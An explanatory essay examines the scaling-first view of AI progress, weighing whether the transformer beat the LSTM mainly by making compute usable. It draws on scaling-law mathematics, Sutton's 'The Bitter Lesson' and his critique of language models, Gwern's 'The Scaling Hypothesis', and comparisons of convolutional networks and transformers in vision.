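# The scaling-first view of AI progress and its reading of the transformer

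## What the claim says and how a transformer lets computation grow

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Almost every large one today is a transformer, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them then at Google. An architecture specifies which computations a network performs and how its parts connect, but not its size or training data. Before 2017 the usual choice for text was the recurrent network, which processes a text one step at a time and carries a summary forward. The standard version was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Language models have improved greatly since the switch, but over the same years developers also used far more computation to train them. So it isn't obvious whether the transformer let networks do something that LSTMs could not, or was mainly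 a way to use more computation.

People who take a scaling-first view of AI favor the latter answer. They hold that AI advances mainly because more computation goes into general learning methods, and that the choice of architecture matters less. Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) and Gwern Branwen's "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) are two well-known essays in this spirit. Applied to the transformer, the view tends to bundle three claims:

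1. The transformer's main value was to make more compute usable.
2. Older architectures would have reached the same results at greater cost.
3. At equal compute, architectures perform about equally.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the switch to transformers let a laboratory run 1,000 times as many operations on the same budget, and that a transformer also needed only a fifth as many operations as an LSTM to do equally well. Most of the benefit would come from the extra operations, so claim 1 would be true. Claim 3 would be false, because the LSTM would do worse at equal compute. The example doesn't settle claim 2, which depends on whether the factor of five stays the same as the models grow or becomes so large that no budget could cover it.

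The inference is stronger in the other direction. If an LSTM with the same compute does about as well, almost the only advantage the transformer has left is that its compute is easier to use.

### Counting operations

Any talk of "equal compute" needs a way to count it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training a model, and the usual estimate is

$$C = 6ND$$

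where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words or bits of words in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the 6. To process one token, the network multiplies a number by each weight and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each weight should change, and that costs about twice as much again. Two plus four is six.

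Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes $6 \times 10^9 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Twenty tokens per parameter is a realistic ratio. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same ratio at nearly 5,000 times the compute.

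The rule leaves out the computation a transformer does to compare tokens with each other, which an LSTM doesn't do. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the length Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, this is only about 5 percent of the total in a network 1,600 units wide. Like a transformer, an LSTM uses each of its weights once per token, so $6ND$ is a fair first estimate for both.

### Why an LSTM has to wait and a transformer doesn't

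An LSTM layer keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. At each token it multiplies the new input by one set of weights and the previous state by another, adds the results, and passes the sum through nonlinear functions that set how much of the old state is kept. The output is the new state.

During training the whole text is available from the start, so the software can do the input multiplications for all tokens at once (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024, *FlashRNN*). But it has to update the state one token at a time, because each update needs the result of the one before. On a 1,024-token text, each LSTM layer makes 1,024 updates in sequence, and the backward half of training goes through the same chain in reverse. Graphics processors (GPUs) are poorly suited to this because they get their speed from doing many thousands of operations at the same time. Developers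 can keep a GPU busy by processing many texts together, but memory limits how many.

A transformer layer has no running summary. It works like this:

1. Each position in the text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. The layer compares a position's query with the key of that position and the keys of all earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights.

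Position 500 needs what the layer below produced for positions 1 to 500, and all of that already exists. It doesn't need position 499's result in its own layer. So the software can stack the queries into one matrix $Q$, the keys into $K$ and the values into $V$, and compute every position together:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns scores into weights. A mask removes the scores for later positions, since otherwise the model could look up the token it is supposed to predict. One pass over the text then yields a prediction at every position, each based only on what came before. The layers still run one after another, as they do in an LSTM.

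The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows faster than the text. Position 1 requires one, position 2 requires two, and position 1,024 requires 1,024, for a total of $1{,}024 \times 1{,}025 / 2 = 524{,}800$ for each attention "head" (a layer usually has several). Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons, while an LSTM's updates only double. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with $n$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token, an attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$. Attention therefore takes fewer operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$, which was normal for the sentences they translated.

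All of this concerns training. When a transformer writes text, it produces one token at a time, like an LSTM, because each prediction depends on the token before it.

It also turns out that the LSTM's waiting is less absolute than it looks. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way around it at Apple. Their software guesses all the states at once, checks how far each guess misses what the update rule would give, and corrects them together by Newton's method, which replaces a hard equation with a series of linear ones. Software can merge linear steps in pairs, so a chain of 1,024 takes about 10 rounds, and three corrections were enough in all their cases. This ran up to 665 times faster than a plain step-by-step version. With it they trained LSTM-style models of about 7 billion parameters to a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size. (Perplexity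 measures error in predicting text; lower is better.)

However, the method does extra arithmetic, and Danieli and colleagues had to simplify the LSTM so that the numbers in its state no longer mix from one step to the next. They also borrowed some components from Mamba, a newer architecture. Still, the result suggests that recurrent networks don't always have to be trained step by step, as LSTMs were in 2017.

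### What the 2017 paper reported

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they avoided recurrence because it "precludes parallelization within training examples", a limit that matters more as texts get longer. They tested the transformer on translation, training it on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. By their estimate, the base model took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations over 12 hours, and the big model took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ over 3.5 days.

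The big model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, measured by BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches human ones. Google's earlier LSTM-based system had scored 24.6 with the same estimated training compute. The base model scored 27.3 with about a seventh of that compute. Taken at face value, these results seem to count against claim 3, that architectures perform about equally at equal compute.

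But Vaswani and colleagues estimated their compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU, rather than by counting operations as $6ND$ does. For the base model that is 12 hours × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations per second, which gives the $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. For a recurrent system, the same method counts time when the chips sat partly idle as if they were running at the assumed speed. So the comparison shows that transformers produced better translations per hour of GPU time, but it can't show how much of that came from busier chips and how much from better use of each operation.

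Vaswani and colleagues had another argument for attention besides parallel training. In a recurrent network, information from the first token has to survive every update in between before it can affect the last one. Attention connects any two positions directly, and they expected such short paths to make long-range connections easier to learn. This argument is about what the network can learn, so it would hold even on a chip that did one operation at a time. Because "Attention Is All You Need" makes both arguments, it doesn't settle the question in favor of the scaling-first reading.

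### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

To tell the two apart, researchers compare how loss falls as compute grows. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale). A scaling law is a curve fitted to many training runs, and a common form is

$$L = E + aC^{-b}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the part of language that nobody could predict. The constant $a$ sets how high the rest of the loss starts, and $b$ sets how fast it falls. The exponent $b$ is small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a curve without $E$, found a value of about 0.05, so halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times more compute.

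Now take an old method with constants $a$ and $b$ and a new one with $a'$ and $b'$. $E$ is the same for both, since it belongs to the text. The old method spends $C$, and the new one reaches the same loss with some other amount $C'$:

$$aC^{-b} = a'C'^{-b'}$$

Solving for the new method's compute gives

$$C' = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/b'} C^{b/b'}$$

and dividing $C$ by it gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one:

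$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,1 - b/b'}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, but it can still be large. With $b = b' = 0.1$ and an $a'$ only 20 percent below $a$, the gain is $1.25^{10}$, or about 9. Two architectures said to perform "about equally" because their losses are close can therefore need very different amounts of compute to reach the same loss.

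If $b'$ is larger than $b$, the gain grows with compute, and the improvement is called scale-dependent. With $b = 0.05$ and $b' = 0.1$, the gain grows as the square root of $C$, so a hundredfold larger budget makes it ten times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method whose gain is a factor of 2 at $10^{15}$ operations and a factor of 1,000 at $10^{25}$. Such a method can be worse than the old one at small scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers may therefore overlook it.

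$C$ in the formula is the old method's compute. If the gain is expressed in terms of the new method's compute instead, the exponent becomes $b'/b - 1$, and the gain in the same example grows in direct proportion to compute. Any quoted gain therefore needs to be labeled with the method whose compute it refers to.

Claim 3 requires a gain close to 1 at every scale. Claim 2, that older architectures would have reached the same results with more compute, allows any finite gain. It fails if the older architecture's loss levels off above the loss the new one reaches. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is then undefined, because no amount of compute would be enough. With a gain of 1,000, claim 2 would still be true, but no one would have enough compute to get the result with the older architecture.

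### Two meanings of "efficiency"

The formula counts operations and ignores how long they take, so it doesn't reflect claim 1, that the transformer made more compute usable. Calling the transformer "more efficient" can mean that it runs more operations per second on real chips, which is the basis for claim 1, or that it reaches a lower loss with the same number of operations, which is the subject of claim 3.

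The standard measure of speed is model FLOPs utilization. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that run language models, defines it as the rate at which a model's operations get done, divided by the peak rate of the chips. Real values are well below 100 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for its model's main training run on Nvidia B300 GPUs, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. One such chip would finish the $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations of the earlier example in about 15 hours at peak and almost three days at 21 percent, with the same loss in both cases.

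Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) stress in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that a low operation count doesn't guarantee speed. The count leaves out how many operations have to wait for others, as in recurrence, and how much time is spent fetching data from memory. Measured speed, however, depends on the chip, the software and even the programmer's skill. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas. A strong version of claim 1 implies that the transformer is one of these cases.

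An experiment by Pöppel and colleagues shows both kinds of efficiency. They trained a transformer with 162 million parameters and an LSTM with 164 million on the same 15 billion tokens, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. By the $6ND$ rule, each run took about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The transformer was faster, finishing in 2.9 hours against the LSTM's 5.9. It also reached a lower loss with nearly the same compute, with a perplexity of 17.9 against 22.2, a gap that faster chips would not close. When they ran the same LSTM with less optimized code, training took 9.6 hours, but the perplexity was almost unchanged at 22.1.

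## Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and his rejection of language models

The scaling-first view owes much of its following to a historical argument that Richard Sutton made in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from March 2019. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. As the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among people who build large language models. But Sutton himself doubts that those models follow it.

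### The argument and its four histories

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because computation keeps getting cheaper. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he uses a rate of doubling every 18 months. At that rate, the same money buys about 100 times as much computation after ten years. But most researchers work as if available computation were fixed, because a typical project ends before the growth makes much difference.

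If computation were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Built-in knowledge does help at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but the gains later level off. It also complicates the system, which can make extra computation harder to use. Eventually another approach overtakes it through search (trying out many possibilities) or learning (adjusting to data or experience).

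Sutton's first case is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search on special hardware. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to reduce the search their programs needed. Programs that searched on a large scale did better, helped by self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate which positions lead to a win.

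In the 1970s, the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers had written programs to look for edges, "generalized cylinders" (tube-like shapes that stand in for objects), or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image). Neural networks that learn their own features replaced all of these methods.

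Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. In notes on the essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen points out that IBM's Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second but evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expertise.

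AlphaZero, a later program from Google DeepMind, fits the lesson much better, since it learned chess from the rules and self-play alone. Yet Nielsen guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Sutton can accept that, because he says only that general methods win "ultimately". Nielsen objects that the word could mean 5 years or 100, so it doesn't help a researcher decide what to do now.

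### Does the lesson extend to the transformer?

Sutton never mentions transformers or language models in the essay, although Vaswani and colleagues had published the transformer paper in 2017. He argues against building human knowledge into AI systems. He discusses network design only in the passage on vision, where he writes that modern networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small filter everywhere in an image, so a network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect it elsewhere.

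This exception is a bit awkward for Sutton, because he ends the essay by advising against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Convolution builds in a symmetry, since it assumes that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. Sutton doesn't say whether he expects convolution to be discarded too or considers it a harmless minimum of built-in structure. Either way, he isn't arguing that network design is unimportant.

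Others read the essay more broadly. Researchers often ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", which Karpathy explains as set up to benefit automatically from more computation, and they assume that language models are. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, the economist Joy Buchanan (2026) explains scaling as larger models, more data and more compute. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Gwern Branwen wrote of "large simple architectures like RNNs or Transformers", apparently treating either as suitable.

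The argument for this extension is roughly that general methods that can absorb more computation win in the long run. The transformer is such a method because an attention layer contains no grammar or dictionary, only weights learned from text. On this view, the transformer won because it could absorb more computation.

This works well if the rival is a language program with hand-written rules, but less well if it is an LSTM, which also has no built-in grammar or dictionary. The transformer and the LSTM both learn from text, so Sutton's contrast between built-in knowledge and learning doesn't separate them. Choosing between them requires his other test, whether a method continues to improve as computation grows. A transformer could do better on that test because it uses more of a chip's capacity at once, which would support the first of the three claims, that its main value was to make more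 compute usable. It could also do better because it gets more out of each operation, which would count against the third, that architectures perform about equally at equal compute. The four histories contain no evidence that distinguishes these explanations.

The histories are also in tension with the third claim in general. In each of them, the winning method gains more from additional computation while its rival levels off, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. If all methods did equally well with equal compute, there would be no bitter lesson. A defender could answer that the third claim covers only general learning methods, and that differences among those are small. That may be true, but Sutton offers no evidence for it, because he never compares one general-purpose network with another.

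### The objection that the ingenuity only moved

About a week after Sutton's essay came out, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human knowledge had merely moved to a different part of the work. He also started from convolution, which people designed so that a network wouldn't have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He added that for most problems, somebody still has to design a suitable architecture and training procedure. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI now succeeds without human involvement.

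Brooks made a similar point about data. One vision network read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different kinds of light. A network could learn this from enough labeled pictures, but in his view the labels are another way of building in human knowledge.

His remaining objections were about cost. He thought the approach was unsustainable because chips were improving more slowly and large training runs were already too expensive for university departments. So far companies have kept paying, and Buchanan cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year. Nielsen had expected something like this, and listed the willingness to spend more on training among the reasons the lesson would continue to hold as Moore's law slowed.

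Sutton best answers the point about architecture in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, where he says the essay doesn't rule out clever algorithms and that researchers need "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". On this account, knowledge about how to learn differs from knowledge about chess openings or vocal tracts because it carries over from one problem to the next and becomes more useful as computation grows. Attention is a good example, since Vaswani and colleagues tested it mainly on translation and developers now use it in almost every large language model. Inventing the transformer is therefore the kind of work Sutton wants researchers to do. To keep his lesson, though, he has to concede Brooks's point that design matters.

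Built-in knowledge still seems to help in some fields. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the right symmetries are built into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. Language is plausibly such a field, which would help explain why general methods have done so well there.

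### Why Sutton thinks language models fall short

Brooks's point about data has held up better, and Sutton now makes a version of it. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people use his essay to justify scaling up language models, which they see as the one scalable way to put huge amounts of compute into learning about the world. Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects them to run out of such text and lose to systems that get their data from experience, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson.

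Sutton had already set out the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, his former student and a leading figure behind AlphaGo. They predicted that agents would surpass people by learning "predominantly from experience".

In the interview with Patel, Sutton gave further reasons that don't depend on the supply of text. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas he wants a system that predicts what will happen and checks its predictions against the result. A language model also has no goal in the outside world, so nothing in its setup makes one answer better than another. It also stops learning when training ends, so its weights stay the same even if a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

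Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that starting from human knowledge had turned out badly in every earlier case. He said he was speculating about why, but suggested that people get locked into their first approach. He also said, "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" and called it an observation about the previous 70 years that needn't hold for the next 70.

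Patel replied on October 4 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), accepting much of the criticism. He agreed that most of a language model's compute goes into running it after training, when it learns nothing, and that training takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. But he disagreed that imitation and learning from experience are opposites. Developers had used reinforcement learning to get models trained on human text to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody knew how to do this with reinforcement learning from scratch, because a model has to get some answers right before it can learn from rewards.

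He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step toward solar panels. His other example was Go. AlphaGo started from human games and still became better than any human player, although AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was better still. Patel expects the same order for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can do. He expects language models to get there first and their successors to follow Sutton's plan.

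Patel has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether language models are a useful starting point. The Olympiad result is the kind one would expect if imitation prepares a model for learning from rewards. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, so a system doesn't have to discover how the world works. That limits what the result proves, but it doesn't show that starting from human text does harm. Deep Blue also fits Patel's account, since it reached its milestone using plenty of human knowledge, and methods that relied less on such knowledge replaced it only later. Neither Patel nor Sutton can show how far language models will go before something replaces them.

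Sutton has since worded his view a little more carefully. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, and "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, he said that people will have to wait and see whether another approach supersedes language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

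### Oak Lab and the OaK design

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton's view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". The lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as it acts and uses only 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology because just storing that many parameters would probably take more power. He said it could become possible in five to ten years.

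The plan rests on a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned way of acting that brings about some result. In his abstract for a 2025 talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton describes how the agent would keep forming new abstractions in five steps. A baby with a noisy toy, similar to one in a video he showed at MIT, can serve as an illustration:

1. The agent constructs a feature, something it can detect about its situation, such as the toy making a sound.
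2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, such as picking the toy up and shaking it.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts what will follow if it acts this way.
5. It plans with the model, so that it can think in terms of whole actions instead of single muscle movements.

All parts of the agent keep learning throughout its life. This is difficult because a neural network that trains on something new often loses what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves after an error, and letting the agent learn the step sizes as well. Most would become tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that need to change. A network that has trained for a long time can also lose its ability to learn, so a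 second technique, continual backprop, regularly adds new units with random weights.

None of this has yet produced a large-scale working system. The Tech reports that Sutton said at MIT, "We don't have it yet", and gave that as the main reason he couldn't show large examples. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026) reports that he said in Shanghai in July that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. His forecast that learning from experience will overtake language models therefore rests on the historical pattern and his arguments about goals and feedback, while language models already have results.

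Still, Sutton disagrees with people who cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to keep scaling today's models. He thinks more compute won't be enough and AI needs a new design. But he uses "architecture" to mean the whole agent, including its goals, learning method and planning, not just the layout of a neural network. His complaints about language models would apply equally to an LSTM trained on the same text, which would also imitate people and stop learning when training ended. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could use the new learning algorithms to train a language model, provided they started from scratch. So Sutton's rejection of language models doesn't depend on whether the transformer was better than the LSTM or only easier to scale.

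## Gwern's "The Scaling Hypothesis" and the case that older networks would have worked

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and independent researcher, compared general-purpose networks with one another, which Sutton never did. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, prompted by OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, argued that GPT-3's abilities came from its scale, and that recurrent networks would probably have developed them too if someone had paid for enough compute.

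### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of Internet text, but it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This way it could do some arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from the SAT college entrance exam. Gwern called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and stressed that nobody had designed GPT-3 to do it.

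Little about GPT-3 was new except its size. Gwern described the design as a "magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018" that could take in only a short stretch of text at a time. GPT-3's loss was about what the trend from smaller models predicted, although he had suspected that the benefits of size were already tapering off and that going much beyond 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, from August 2024, he called GPT-3 "the crucial test", because if scaling didn't work, such a large increase in size should have produced nothing important.

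Gwern conjectured that predicting text would teach a network arithmetic because a large network contains many possible partial solutions that compete to predict the data. Memorizing sums works at first, but the Internet contains too many to memorize, so eventually the simplest way to predict them is to learn how to add.

Gwern also argued that the last small reductions in loss matter most. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character because the choice comes up so rarely. Mistakes in reasoning affect the average loss even less.

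All of this is good evidence that scale gave a transformer new abilities. It doesn't show what scale would have done for an LSTM, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both transformers.

### The loss formula

To estimate how far scaling could go, Gwern used the curve that OpenAI had published with GPT-3:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

$C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and $3{,}640^{-0.048}$ is about 0.675, so the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would multiply the loss by $1{,}000^{-0.048}$, or about 0.72, bringing it to 1.24.

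Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this comparison seems to mix units. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which gives bits. Scaling-law papers, including Kaplan et al., normally use natural logarithms. If the 1.73 figure does too, the comparable loss for GPT-2 is 2.3, and GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter. That would make Gwern's case slightly more striking, because a smaller drop in loss brought the new abilities.

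The figure of 1.24 is an extrapolation from 2020, and Gwern made it conditional on the curve continuing for another three orders of magnitude. The formula has no $E$ term for unpredictable text, so it can't hold forever. It also doesn't predict abilities, and Gwern answered "I don't know" when he asked what a further 30 percent improvement would let a model do.

### The strong and weak hypotheses

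Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis has a condition that people often omit. It applies only "once we find a scalable architecture", meaning one that repeats much the same structure throughout, as Gwern thinks the brain does. His examples are self-attention and convolutions. After that, according to the hypothesis, developers only have to make the networks bigger. Larger networks will develop more sophisticated behavior because nothing simpler does as well across so many tasks and so much data.

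The strong hypothesis requires a network design that keeps improving as it grows, which somebody first has to find. It would hold for two such designs even if one needed ten times as much compute as the other at every scale.

Gwern contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind. It holds that AI needs several different algorithms that together do what the parts of a mammalian brain do. Each algorithm can benefit from scale, but researchers have to invent and tune them one at a time, and large amounts of compute are useful partly because they help researchers find them. Gwern was an outsider who inferred DeepMind's view from its emphasis on neuroscience and from systems such as Agent57, which combined many techniques to play Atari games.

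Both versions leave room for new architectures but differ over how much remains to be invented. On the strong version, one general design may be enough, and researchers already had candidates by 2020.

### "Even RNNs probably would've worked"

In "The Scaling Hypothesis", Gwern lists reasons he once had for doubting that text prediction would lead to intelligence. Perhaps there wasn't enough text, or perhaps abstraction needed "an entirely different architecture to work at all". After GPT-3, he decided these worries were mistaken. He then wrote of recurrent networks, "Even RNNs probably would've worked", and added that transformers seem to be mostly about efficiency.

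The first part of Gwern's argument is the second of the three claims, that older architectures would have reached the same results at greater cost. The part about efficiency could support the first claim, that the transformer made more compute usable, if transformers run more operations per second. If they instead get more out of each operation, it could support an argument against the third claim. Gwern's first reason is that large recurrent networks are much more expensive to train, which fits both readings. The second is that their training is much harder to spread over several machines, which supports the first claim.

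In a footnote, Gwern leans further toward the first claim. He mentions papers showing that transformers are mathematically similar to recurrent networks or to Hopfield networks, an older type of network that stores patterns. He suggests that what matters about transformers is therefore "not any inherent new capability" but something like being easier to train on current hardware.

In the passage, Gwern never makes the third claim, that architectures perform about equally at equal compute, and his phrase "much more expensive" leaves it open.

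His evidence for the second claim was indirect. Recurrent networks had done well in other fields. DeepMind's MuZero used one to plan moves in board games, and OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl used one to adapt to whatever it was holding. The DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick had found that meta-learning appeared in systems with memory regardless of their architecture. This is probably Gwern's best evidence, since meta-learning was what had impressed him about GPT-3. But Botvinick was describing reinforcement learning on sets of related tasks, not the prediction of Internet text.

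The mathematical similarities are weaker support, because one network may need far more data or compute than another to learn a function that both can represent. Nobody had trained a recurrent language model at anything like GPT-3's scale, so Gwern's "probably" was a judgment.

Gwern's own account of loss also gives a reason for caution. If the last few hundredths of a bit of improvement come from reasoning, an LSTM could come close to a transformer's average loss and still lack much of what makes the transformer useful. He notes that these late gains depend on connecting distant pieces of text. A recurrent network has to carry information from the earlier piece through every step in between.

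### Does attention matter at scale? The evidence from images

Gwern went further and suggested that large networks might not need attention at all. He pointed out that fully connected networks, which are among the simplest, worked surprisingly well on many tasks. In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he came close to the third claim when he wrote that the choice among attention, convolutions and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, a kind of fully connected network) "all washes out at scale".

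Computer vision is a good test of the claim that older networks would have worked. Convolutional networks dominated the field before transformers, and unlike LSTMs they can process all positions at once, so sequential computation can't explain a poor result.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them like words. They also ran the first large comparison between attention and convolution, training seven convolutional networks, six transformers and five hybrids on the same large image collection. The transformers needed about a quarter to half as much compute as the convolutional networks to reach the same performance, averaged over five datasets.

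But the convolutional networks in that study were ResNets, a design from 2015. Liu and colleagues updated the design in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022). After training on a large dataset, their networks matched or outperformed transformers of similar size and ran slightly faster.

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to much larger compute budgets. The Google DeepMind researchers used NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021, without changing the architecture. They trained networks of various sizes on about 4 billion labeled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Loss fell along a power law, as it does for language models. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and compared the networks' accuracy with published results for transformers.

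| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

An additional training technique raised the convolutional network's score to 90.4 percent. Smith and colleagues concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", and that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and trains stably.

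The match is impressive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Smith and colleagues didn't retrain the transformers, which had learned from an earlier version of the image collection with about 3 billion images. They also measured compute in hours and optimized their networks for the TPU-v4. They estimate that the convolutional network would have needed 250,000 core-hours on the older TPU-v3 (the paper prints "250", evidently leaving out the thousands). The first two transformers in the table took 210,000 and 230,000, so the convolutional network's small lead on the TPU-v4 would become a small deficit on the TPU-v3.

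More recent work gives the third claim less support. In *DiCo*, Ai, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a convolutional network for generating images and compared it with a diffusion transformer, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. They scored the images by FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. In their most useful test, the networks had about 33 million parameters each, used nearly the same number of operations and trained for the same 400,000 steps. Attention scored 54.0 and plain convolution scored 54.8. Adding a small component that strengthens or weakens each feature according to its average over the whole image improved convolution's score to 50.0.

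So, as Gwern had suggested, attention wasn't necessary for good results. But the design still mattered at equal compute, and the overall layout mattered more than the choice between attention and convolution. When Ai and colleagues rearranged the transformer to process the image at several resolutions, its score improved from 67.2 to 54.0 with 30 percent fewer operations.

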